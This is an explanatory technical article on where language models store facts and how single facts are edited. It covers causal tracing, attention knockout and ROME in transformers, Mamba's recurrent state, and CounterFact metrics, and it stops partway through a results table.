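# Locating and editing facts in state-space language models

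## What are a stored fact, a model edit and a state-space model?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the network's weights, usually billions of them, until those probabilities fit a very large body of text. Much of that text states facts, and a trained model will normally continue "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", although nobody entered this fact as a record. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to find where in the network such answers come from and to change single facts without retraining the model. They have worked almost entirely on transformers, the dominant design. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, handle earlier text differently, so findings about facts in transformers may not hold for them.

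### Facts and edits

Researchers write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays the sport, basketball). They give the model a prompt containing $s$ and $r$ and test whether it assigns $o$ a high probability as the next token. The triple describes the model's behaviour and does not imply that the network stores facts one by one. Only experiments can settle whether a particular part of the weights stores the fact about Michael Jordan. "Parametric knowledge" is the neutral term for whatever training has left in the weights.

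A model edit changes a few weights so that the model outputs a new object $o^*$ in place of $o$. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) gives the example of replacing France with England in the fact (Emmanuel Macron, is the President of, France). After a successful edit, the model gives England a higher probability than France on the original prompt (efficacy) and on paraphrases of it (generalisation). The edit must also leave facts about similar subjects unchanged, so that the model still links Joe Biden to the United States (specificity). Without the specificity condition, an edit that made the model output "England" for every question about presidents could get a perfect score.

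All three measures compare only two candidate answers. An edit that leaves England at 2% and France at 1% counts as effective, even if the model's most probable next word is something else. High scores therefore show that the edit changed the relative probabilities of the two answers, but not that the model now states the new fact.

### Residual stream, attention and MLP

Transformers and Mamba share a common frame. Each token starts as a vector $h^{(0)}$ of $d$ numbers, and each layer $\ell$ computes an output $u^{(\ell)}$ and adds it:

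$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + u^{(\ell)}$$

This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the prompt's final token into probabilities for the next token.

In a transformer, two modules produce the layer's contribution. The first is attention, which computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It scores the current token's query against the keys of all tokens so far, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using these weights. For a whole sequence, the formula is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top)V$, with a mask that hides later tokens. The second module is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block), which processes each token separately. It widens the token's vector with one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and narrows the vector again with a second matrix.

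This division makes transformers convenient to study, because information moves between tokens only through attention. Causal tracing, which linked factual recall to particular places in a transformer, relied on this division. So did ROME, an editing method that changes the MLP's second matrix in one layer.

### The recurrent state

A transformer keeps the key and value of every earlier token in the KV cache, which grows with the prompt. A recurrent network instead keeps an array $S$ of fixed size. At each token it computes a new $S$ from the old one and the token's input, so the layer can access earlier input only through $S$. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) argue that attention is effective but inefficient because it does not compress the context at all, and that a recurrent model is efficient but limited by how well it compresses the context.

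A state-space model updates its state by a linear rule:

$$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t S_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at token $t$ and $y_t$ is the output. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ sets how the input is added to the state, and $C_t$ sets how the layer forms its output from the state. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) includes one more term, $D_t x_t$, which carries the input to the output without going through the state.

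Earlier state-space models applied the same coefficients at every token. Mamba is selective: $B_t$, $C_t$ and a timestep $\Delta_t$ all depend on the current token, and the timestep in turn determines the decay through $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, where $A$ holds learned negative numbers. As Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, summarise it, a large timestep overwrites the running state and a small one lets it persist. Gu and Dao work out the simplest case, with a single state value, $A = -1$ and $B = 1$, and the update becomes a weighted average:

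$$S_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,S_{t-1} + \lambda_t x_t$$

with $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1, computed from the token. If $\lambda$ stays at 0.01 for a hundred tokens, about 37% of an earlier value is still there at the end. If it stays at 0.5, ten tokens cut that value to a thousandth.

Selection, which means letting the coefficients depend on the token, matters a good deal for text. In one of Gu and Dao's 2023 tests, a small model had to reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among filler. Without a gate, the model reached 18.3% accuracy with fixed coefficients and 97.0% with token-dependent ones. Mamba's successors have kept selection.

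### One token through a Mamba block

The largest Mamba-1 model, with 2.8 billion parameters, is a stack of 64 blocks of the same design on a residual stream 2,560 numbers wide. In the notation used here, with $h_t$ for the block's (normalised) input at token $t$, the steps that Sen Sharma and colleagues set out are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
a_t &= W_a h_t \\
x_t &= \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathrm{Conv}(a_{t-3}, \dots, a_t)) \\
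y_t &= \mathrm{Scan}(x_1, \dots, x_t) \\
g_t &= \mathrm{SiLU}(W_g h_t) \\
u_t &= W_o (y_t \otimes g_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

For the token "Jordan", the projection $W_a$ expands the vector from 2,560 numbers to 5,120, one for each channel. A short convolution then replaces each channel's value with a weighted sum of that value and the same channel's values at the three preceding tokens. This width of four tokens is the default in Hugging Face's implementation. *From Markov to Laplace*, a 2025 paper on how Mamba learns from its prompt, treats the convolution as a local memory. The convolution is the first point in the block where "Michael" can affect the result for "Jordan". SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the identity for large positive ones.

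The scan comes next. Small projections of $x_t$ produce the timestep, $B_t$ and $C_t$, and each of the 5,120 channels updates its own few state values by the linear rule above and emits one number of $y_t$. (The name comes from the parallel-scan algorithm, with which a graphics processor computes the recurrence without stepping through the prompt one token at a time.)

In a second branch, the projection $W_g$ also expands the input $h_t$ to 5,120 numbers, and applying SiLU to these gives the gate $g_t$. The block multiplies $y_t$ and $g_t$ element by element, so a channel whose gate is near zero contributes almost nothing, whatever its state holds. $W_o$ then projects the product back down to 2,560 numbers, and the block adds this output $u_t$ to the residual stream.

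A Mamba block thus has no separate attention module or MLP. Gu and Dao designed it by merging an earlier state-space block with a gated MLP, and removing the convolution and the scan leaves an ordinary gated MLP. The block both moves information between tokens and transforms it at each token, using one output matrix, whereas a transformer has a separate module for each task. The three projections, $W_a$, $W_g$ and $W_o$, hold most of the weights, with $6d^2$ per block, or about 39 million. Over 64 blocks, they account for about 2.5 billion of the 2.8 billion parameters, which makes them the natural candidates for editing a fact.

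*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) introduced Mamba-2, which groups the channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels. All channels in a head share one timestep and one decay factor. Jiang and Zhang count 80 heads per layer in the 2.7-billion-parameter version, against 5,120 channels with separate timesteps in Mamba-1 2.8B. Dao and Gu also moved the calculation of the timestep, $B_t$ and $C_t$ to the start of the block, and added a normalisation step before $W_o$. The new layout made much larger states practical, at least eight times the size of Mamba-1's. Mamba-3 places MLP layers between the recurrent ones (*Mamba-3 Part 1*), so of the three versions only Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 lack MLPs. Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with some attention layers. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5, for instance, has Mamba-2, attention and mixture-of-experts layers, the last being a kind of MLP in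 which only some parts are active for each token.

### Two memories

Mamba compresses the current prompt into a state of fixed size. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, as in a transformer, and the weights do not change while the model runs.

The state normally starts empty. Dao and Gu note that an operator who packs several unrelated texts into one long sequence can set $A_t = 0$ at each boundary to stop anything from passing into the next text. An operator can also save a state and resume from it later, but this carries over only information from the earlier prompt.

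The earlier prompt, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", doesn't contain the word "basketball", and the state is empty before the first token, so the answer has to come from the weights. If the prompt had begun with a story in which Michael Jordan plays only cricket, the model could answer "cricket" using information carried in the state. An answer can be changed through either the weights or the state, but a change to the weights affects every later prompt, while a change to the state lasts only for the current text.

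The two memories interact. When one layer adds information about basketball to the residual stream at "Jordan", the layers above receive it as input and can write it into their own states. A recalled fact may therefore remain in the recurrent state for the rest of the prompt, so finding it there would not show that the state is where the model stores it.

### How large the state is

Mamba-1 2.8B has 64 layers with 5,120 channels each. Gu and Dao used 16 state values per channel in their speed benchmark and in several of their comparisons, and Hugging Face's documentation lists 16 as the default. That gives

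$$64 \times 5{,}120 \times 16 = 5{,}242{,}880$$

or about 5.2 million numbers, whether the prompt has five tokens or five thousand. The weights outnumber them by more than 500 to one.

The usual transformer for comparison is Pythia-2.8B, from a suite of open models that *Pythia* (2023) presented for this kind of research. It has 32 layers and the same width as Mamba, 2,560. For each token it caches one key and one value vector per layer, or $32 \times 2 \times 2{,}560 = 163{,}840$ numbers. At 32 tokens the cache is the same size as Mamba's state, and it grows with each further token. Both models were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and at that length the cache holds about 336 million numbers, 64 times as many as the state.

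Mamba's convolution also stores the three preceding inputs in every channel. Counting these raises the prompt length at which a transformer's cache matches Mamba's memory in size from 32 tokens to 38. With a state eight times larger, as in Mamba-2, that length is 256 tokens, not counting the convolution. Most factual-recall experiments use a single short sentence as the prompt, and at that length Mamba's state is at least as large as the transformer's cache. Lack of storage space is therefore unlikely to explain any difference between the two on such prompts.

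Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B are well matched in other respects too. Both were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, split by the same tokeniser. In 2023, Gu and Dao measured average scores of 63.3% for Mamba and 59.1% for Pythia on a set of common-sense benchmarks. In 2024, Dao and Gu found that Mamba-2 scored about the same as Mamba-1 on a similar set. All of these models are small by present standards, as are the pure Mamba models that Wang and Reid studied in 2026, which have 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters.

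### Why the location of facts in Mamba is an open question

For the model to answer "basketball" after "of", something has to travel from "Jordan" to the end of the prompt. In a transformer it travels through attention, which assigns a separate weight to each pair of tokens, and a researcher can set one such weight to zero. In Mamba, the part of the output $y_t$ that derives from an earlier token $j$ is

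$$C_t\,A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{j+1}\,B_j\,x_j$$

and by the time the model reaches token $t$, the state has already summed this with the contributions of all the other tokens. The convolution offers a side route, but only over three tokens per layer. Beyond that range, the subject or whatever the model has recalled about it must pass through the state.

Which weights to edit depends on where the model retrieves the fact. It might retrieve the sport at "Jordan", in which case the state carries "basketball" and the weights to change are the ones that process the subject. Or the state might carry little more than the subject's identity, and later layers might retrieve the sport at the final token. The model might also do some of both, and the mix may differ from one relation to another.

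Sen Sharma and colleagues give a reason to expect the transformer's pattern in Mamba too. Any model that processes text from left to right can identify a subject only after reading its full name, so the last token of the name is the earliest useful place to retrieve facts about it. This argument addresses the position in the prompt, but not which of the 64 layers retrieve the facts, or whether the knowledge lies mainly in $W_a$, $W_g$ or $W_o$ or is spread across all three.

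## How do researchers find where a transformer recalls a fact?

The basic method is activation patching. A researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies one internal activation from the first run into the second, and measures how much the answer changes. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which applies this method to factual recall. Much of the later work on factual recall uses or questions causal tracing.

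### Causal tracing on one prompt

Take the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", with "basketball" as the right answer $o$.

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researcher saves the residual-stream vector $h$ at every token and layer. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors $h^{(0)}$ of "Michael" and "Jordan" before the first layer. The noise makes the name unusable, so the model's probability for "basketball" falls. The restored run begins with the same noisy vectors, but at one token and one layer the researcher overwrites $h$ with the saved clean vector, then lets the model compute the rest normally. If the probability of "basketball" recovers, the answer depends on something in the restored vector.

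The numbers in this table are invented:

| Run | Probability of "basketball" |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 |
| Corrupted | 0.10 |
| Restored at "Jordan", layer 15 | 0.35 |
| Restored at "plays", layer 15 | 0.12 |

The total effect of the noise is $0.60 - 0.10 = 0.50$. The indirect effect of a restored vector is the part of this that comes back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

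The indirect effect is 0.25 for "Jordan" and 0.02 for "plays". Because the total effect varies between models, Park and Jo (2026) divide the indirect effect by the total effect in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Doing the same here would give 50% and 4%.

Repeating the restored run for each of the six tokens at each of, say, 48 layers fills a grid of 288 cells. The cell for the last token at the last layer is uninformative because the model computes its answer from that vector, so restoring it always restores the whole answer. The effects in the grid do not add up to the total effect, since the same information can pass through many cells. A high value at "Jordan" in layer 15 does not identify the weights responsible, because $h$ is a running total of everything the layers below have added.

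### The early and late sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They chose facts that the model completed correctly and set the noise to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. The noise cut the right answer's probability from 27.0% to 8.47% on average, a drop they report as a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

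Restoration had strong effects in two regions. The late site, at the prompt's last token in the last layers, was expected because the model is about to produce its answer there. The early site, at the subject's last token in the early to middle layers, was a new finding. Restoring just the layer 15 vector at this early site recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half of the loss.

To separate the effects of the MLPs and attention, the researchers restored the outputs of one or the other instead of the whole vector. Restoring one module in a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLPs then recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the prompt's last token.

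In a second test, the researchers restored the clean vector at the subject's last token in some layer, but held the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. Restoring the vector lost its effect in the lowest layers but kept most of it in higher layers. A clean vector in the lowest layers therefore helps only if the MLPs above can process it, and by the higher layers that processing is done. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values produced no such change.

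From this evidence, Meng and colleagues proposed that each MLP in the middle layers takes in a vector that identifies a subject and outputs stored properties of that subject. They proposed that attention in the upper layers then copies the accumulated information to the last token. The editing method ROME is based on this hypothesis.

The same researchers documented exceptions that the averages hide. For a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. In two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers at the subject's last token had a more visible role than in GPT-2 XL.

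### Noise or another subject

A researcher can also corrupt the prompt by swapping in another subject instead of adding noise. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of replacing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in". In the restored run, the researcher then tests which activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt bring back "Paris".

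They built 145 such pairs and repeated the MLP experiment at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL, restoring five layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but no peak stood out with the swap. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with the swap.

Zhang and Nanda prefer the swap because models aren't trained on noisy embeddings. Noise may therefore disrupt the model's other computations as well as removing the name, and those disrupted computations would then process any restored activation. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy the missing name, and on clean prompts they put 0.58 of their attention on it. After a swap, the heads showed the same pattern with the names exchanged, but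 after noise they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that direct this attention recovered the answer completely after a swap (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery) but only about halfway after noise (0.49).

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not dismiss the results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, the swap gave the sharper peak. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the technique as highly sensitive to the noise level. Meng and colleagues found that with noise of one standard deviation instead of three, the total effect became too small to trace.

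A swap, however, can only reveal components that respond differently to the two subjects. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of Angela Merkel and Joe Biden. Components that register "a political leader" behave the same way in both runs, so patching them changes nothing, even if the answer depends on them.

How sharply a fact appears to be localised also depends on the measure used and on how many layers are restored together. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between the two answers' logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities), partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. With swapped subjects, the MLPs' summed effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times in logit difference. Using noise and probability, as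 in the 2022 work, they also found that restoring several layers together gave peaks 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as restoring the same layers one at a time and summing the effects. Some of the sharpness of the early MLP site in GPT-2 XL therefore comes from the method.

### Blocking attention

Causal tracing finds activations that can restore an answer, but it does not show when information moves from one token to another. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) developed attention knockout to study this movement in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They set the attention score between the prompt's last token and a token such as "Jordan" to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. They did this across a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information could still pass through the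 surrounding layers if they blocked only one. Some information may still leak through, because it may already have reached other tokens in layers below the window.

On about 1,200 prompts per model, blocking the subject's tokens in the middle to upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. Information about the relation thus reaches the last token before information about the subject does.

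After further experiments, Geva and colleagues proposed that recall has three steps. First, the model enriches the vector at the subject's last token with related information. They converted this vector into vocabulary scores and examined the 50 highest-ranking tokens. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top tokens also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing the early MLPs at that position in GPT-2 XL, ten layers at a time, reduced this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%. Second, the relation passes to the prompt's last token. Third, attention at that token extracts the requested attribute from the enriched subject. In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, the top-ranked token in at least one attention layer's output was already the model's final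 answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs.

To extract the answer, attention has to select it from many other associations in the subject's own vector, where it ranked only about thousandth on average. Even in these older GPT models, some factual knowledge also appeared to lie in attention weights, not only in MLPs. Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked the subject's tokens to the answer in 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J.

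*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts whose object depends on a stated year and found a second route in four open-weight models. Part of the process fits the three steps, since the year changes the vector at the subject's last token and attention heads then read from that vector. But information about the year also reaches the prompt's last token directly, and the MLPs at that position turn it into a preference for the right object. For most prompts, the models used both routes, and the two contributions added together.

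### Extraction as a linear map

How complicated is the computation that leads from an enriched subject to an answer? For some relations, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, could replace it with one matrix and one vector. Let $h_s$ be the residual stream at the subject's last token in some intermediate layer, and let $F_r(h_s)$ be the vector that the model eventually computes at the prompt's last token when the prompt expresses relation $r$. The function $F_r$ covers all the remaining layers and is highly nonlinear. Hernandez and colleagues approximate it by

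$$F_r(h_s) \approx \beta W_r h_s + b_r$$

They obtain $W_r$ and $b_r$ from the model itself, using eight example subjects. For each example $i$ they compute the Jacobian $J_i$, the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each output number per small change in each input number. Then

$$W_r = \operatorname{mean}_i J_i, \qquad b_r = \operatorname{mean}_i \left[F_r(h_i) - J_i h_i\right]$$

The constant $\beta$, greater than 1, compensates for the fact that the derivatives underestimate how much the output changes from one subject to another.

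Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the linear map and the full model have the same most probable next token. Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. For 48% of them, including "plays the sport of", the map agreed with the model on most subjects. For a company's chief executive, no linear method they tried reached more than 6% faithfulness, although GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies. A map taken from any layer between 7 and 17 approximated the model well, but faithfulness dropped steeply after layer 17. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the later layers discard information about the subject to make room for predicting the next word.

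The map could agree with the model by coincidence, so the researchers also ran it backwards to compute what change to $h_s$ should turn Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar. They then made that change inside the model and checked whether "guitar" became the top answer. For almost all relations, such interventions succeeded more often than the map agreed with the model on unaltered subjects. This is good evidence that the model uses this information when it answers.

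The difference between relations persists in a newer model. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, measured a faithfulness of 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father in OLMo-3-7B. Without using the relation, they estimated how readily the subject's vector yields the answer from the prompt "{subject} is known for", and this score correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 across 28 relations. Linear extraction apparently works where enrichment has already made the answer prominent. A high score can also be uninformative, because for 54 of 91 people, the model's first token for the university they attended was "University".

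### Early attention in Qwen

All the tracing described so far used GPT-style models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied restoration, severing and knockout to 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts per model. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoration again pointed to early MLPs at the subject's last token. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model derived from it, early attention had the larger effect, much of it concentrated in a single layer.

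Severing gave a different result. Choe and colleagues cut the layer where each module's effect was most concentrated and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared:

| Severed module | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | LLaMA-3.2-1B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 83.55% | 83.60% | 89.40% | 69.52% |
| Attention | 8.25% | −0.14% | 10.82% | 31.32% |

By this test, the two Qwen-based models depend less on attention than GPT-2 XL does. Choe and colleagues explain the conflict by arguing that information blocked in one attention layer can take another path, but information blocked in an MLP cannot, because an MLP works on each token alone. They therefore give more weight to knockout, in which they zeroed the outputs of five neighbouring layers at the subject's last token and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were still related to the subject. Zeroing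 early attention substantially lowered this count in the Qwen-based models.

Another possible explanation is that early attention gathers the parts of a name, so that the vector at "Jordan" also reflects "Michael", and the MLPs then recall the fact. In that case, restoring early attention would help a great deal because it supplies the MLPs' input. Severing attention after restoring the vector would do little because the vector already reflects the full name. Knockout cannot rule this out, since zeroing early attention also removes the MLPs' input. However, Choe and colleagues found that the Qwen pattern persisted with 100 subjects whose names were single tokens and had no parts to gather. This suggests that early attention in Qwen does more than assemble names, but the experiments do not establish that it stores the facts.

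The models also do not divide neatly by family. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, knockout pointed to early attention, and one of the larger Qwen-based DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues compared MLP width, number of attention heads, attention type and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the differences.

Later measurements suggest a smaller role for attention. Park and Jo traced LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides. In all four, the main early site was in the MLPs at the subject's last token. In Qwen and Dream, a diffusion model built from Qwen's weights, early attention also contributed, but less than the MLPs. Attention's extra contribution in Qwen appears in both studies, but only Choe and colleagues conclude that it outweighs that of the MLPs.

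In a mixture-of-experts model, the effect of an MLP layer may come from a single expert (one of the small networks that make up the layer) or from several together. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, restored the outputs of these layers at the prompt's last token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the 128 experts in layer 44 accounted for 51.4% of that layer's average effect. In Mixtral-8x7B, the expert they singled out did worse than the other active expert in its layer, and the effect came from the pair of experts that the model had selected for the token.

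### Several paths to one fact

A peak in a causal trace shows where restoration works best on average, but not how many layers must process the subject before the model can answer. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) investigated this in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B using, for each model, 2,000 prompts it answered correctly. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

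The researchers first looked for the layer after which the subject needs no more processing. They "locked" the subject by copying its activations after a given layer into every higher layer, so that those layers could not change them. The earliest layer at which they could lock the subject and the model still answered "German" was on average 4.61 in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen.

They then searched for layers that the model could do without. To test whether layers 4 and 8 are enough, for example, they would feed the clean embedding of "Angela Merkel" straight into layer 4, and the output of layer 4 straight into layer 8. The skipped layers would receive activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English". If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary. The search starts at the embedding and repeatedly takes the longest skip that works,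 until the subject's vector is sufficient.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

In most cases no single layer was enough, so retrieval is distributed in both models. "Non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than LLaMA, where two thirds of the paths skip no layers and the average path skips only 0.7. The vector at the end of a path was often not enough either. When Hochman and colleagues supplied that vector to the upper layers but gave the lower ones Bill Gates's activations, LLaMA no longer gave the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.05%. In those cases the later tokens also needed information about the subject from layers earlier on the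 path.

The evidence for redundancy comes from alternative paths, which Hochman and colleagues found by letting the search continue beyond the layer where the first path had to end. These paths ended much deeper, at layer 13.93 on average in LLaMA and 18.06 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other gave another working path. The search probably misses many more because it is greedy and does not try every combination. But it finds these paths only by intervening, and Hochman and colleagues leave open whether a model ever uses them in an ordinary run. The depth of the paths also depends on the procedure. When the skipped layers received a copy of the subject's own earlier vector instead of Bill Gates's activations, LLaMA's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average, while its primary paths hardly changed.

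Transformers therefore do not all show the same pattern, and whether Mamba resembles them depends partly on which transformer it is compared with. The best-supported finding is that the subject's last token is important in the early to middle layers, which has been observed in GPT, LLaMA and Qwen models under several kinds of intervention. The roles of attention and MLPs vary across models and tests, so if Mamba differs from GPT-2 XL in this respect, recurrence need not be the cause.

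## How are facts edited in a transformer, and does locating them help?

After tracing facts in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis about the middle MLPs by editing one of them. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes a single matrix so that the model links a subject to a new object. It works well for one fact at a time, and its successors can insert thousands. But edits also succeed in layers where causal tracing shows little effect, so a successful edit is weaker evidence of where a fact is stored than it first seemed.

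### A weight matrix as a memory

ROME changes $W$, the second matrix of an MLP. It treats the widened vector that $W$ receives as a key $k$ and the output $v = Wk$ as the value stored under that key. These keys and values are separate from the ones in attention. At the last token of "Michael Jordan", the key would identify the player and the value would contain the information the layer adds about him.

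Let the stored keys be the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values the columns of $V$. With many stored pairs, $W$ cannot return every value exactly, and the best it can do is minimise the total squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. At the minimum,

$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

Meng and colleagues assume that $W$ minimizes this objective, but the MLP was not trained on it, and its real keys and values are unknown. Their edit is optimal only to the extent that the assumption holds.

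### Deriving ROME's update

The new matrix $W'$ must return $v^*$ for the key $k^*$ and otherwise fit the stored pairs as well as possible. This is the same least-squares problem with the constraint $W'k^* = v^*$. Introducing a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W'KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k^{*\top}$$

Subtracting the equation for $W$, and writing $C = KK^\top$, leaves $(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^{*\top}$, or

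$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$$

The constraint then determines $\Lambda$, and the full update is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

The numerator is a column vector times a row vector, which makes a matrix of rank one. The column, $v^* - Wk^*$, is the gap between the desired output and the present one. The row determines which inputs trigger the change. $C$ is the uncentred covariance of the keys, up to a constant factor that cancels out. (It is unrelated to the coefficient $C_t$ of a state-space model.) For any other key $k$, the edit changes the output by

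$$(v^* - Wk^*)\,\frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

so an edit does most damage to keys that overlap with $k^*$ in this sense.

In a small example, $W$ has one row, $(1, 0)$, and stores one fact: the key $(1, 0)$ returns 1. The edit must make the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ return 2. That key now returns 0.6, so the gap is 1.4. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the denominator is $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, and

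$$W' = (1, 0) + 1.4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.84, 1.12)$$

The new key returns 2, but the old one now returns 1.84 instead of 1. If $C$ is instead built from the stored key, plus a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the identity so that it has an inverse, then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\varepsilon & 0 \\ 0 & \varepsilon \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k^* = \left(\frac{0.6}{1+\varepsilon},\ \frac{0.8}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

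For small $\varepsilon$, the second number is far larger than the first, so the edit changes $W$ almost entirely along the second axis, where the old key is zero.

| Choice of $C$ | $W'$ | Output for the new key | Output for the old key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (1.84, 1.12) | 2 | 1.84 |
| Stored key, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | (1.013, 1.740) | 2 | 1.013 |
| Stored key, $\varepsilon \to 0$ | (1, 1.75) | 2 | 1 |

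The identity would be the right choice if the memory also stored a fact under the key $(0, 1)$. Both axes would then be in use, and any edit would have to damage at least one of the two facts. Covariance helps an edit avoid directions that other facts use, but it cannot create free ones. (With the identity and a key of length one, the formula is the delta rule, which some recurrent layers use to update their state.)

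### Finding the key and value for a real fact

To change Michael Jordan's sport to baseball in a language model, ROME needs a key for Jordan, a value for baseball, and an estimate of $C$. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 key vectors recorded while GPT-2 XL processed Wikipedia articles. They sampled from all tokens, not only names.

The key is the MLP's widened vector at the last token of "Jordan". Because this vector depends partly on the preceding text, they averaged it over random prefixes generated by the model (20, according to their implementation notes). Without prefixes, the overall score on their benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

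Gradient descent finds the value while all weights stay frozen. The procedure replaces the MLP's output at "Jordan" with a trial vector $z$ and adjusts $z$ for up to 20 steps to raise the probability of "baseball" after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". A second term in the objective penalises any change in the model's predictions after "Michael Jordan is a", so that the model still treats him as the same person in other respects. The final $z$ is $v^*$, which the formula uses to change $W$ in one step. A complete edit took about two seconds.

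The key doesn't encode the relation, since "plays the sport of" comes after the name. The edited layer therefore produces the new value whenever the name appears, whatever the question. Only the penalty term protects the other facts about the subject, and it sometimes fails. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this "essence drift".

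### CounterFact and ROME's scores

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records, to measure edits. Each record contains a true fact, a false object to insert, two paraphrases of the prompt, and ten prompts about similar subjects that share the true object. For example, if the edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, the similar subjects might include the Louvre. Efficacy is the percentage of original prompts on which the new object is more probable than the true one after the edit, and generalisation is the same measure for the paraphrases. Specificity is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects on which the true object is still more probable than the new one.

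The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a very low value on any one pulls it down sharply. These are the results for 7,500 records on GPT-2 XL in 2022, with one edit at a time:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
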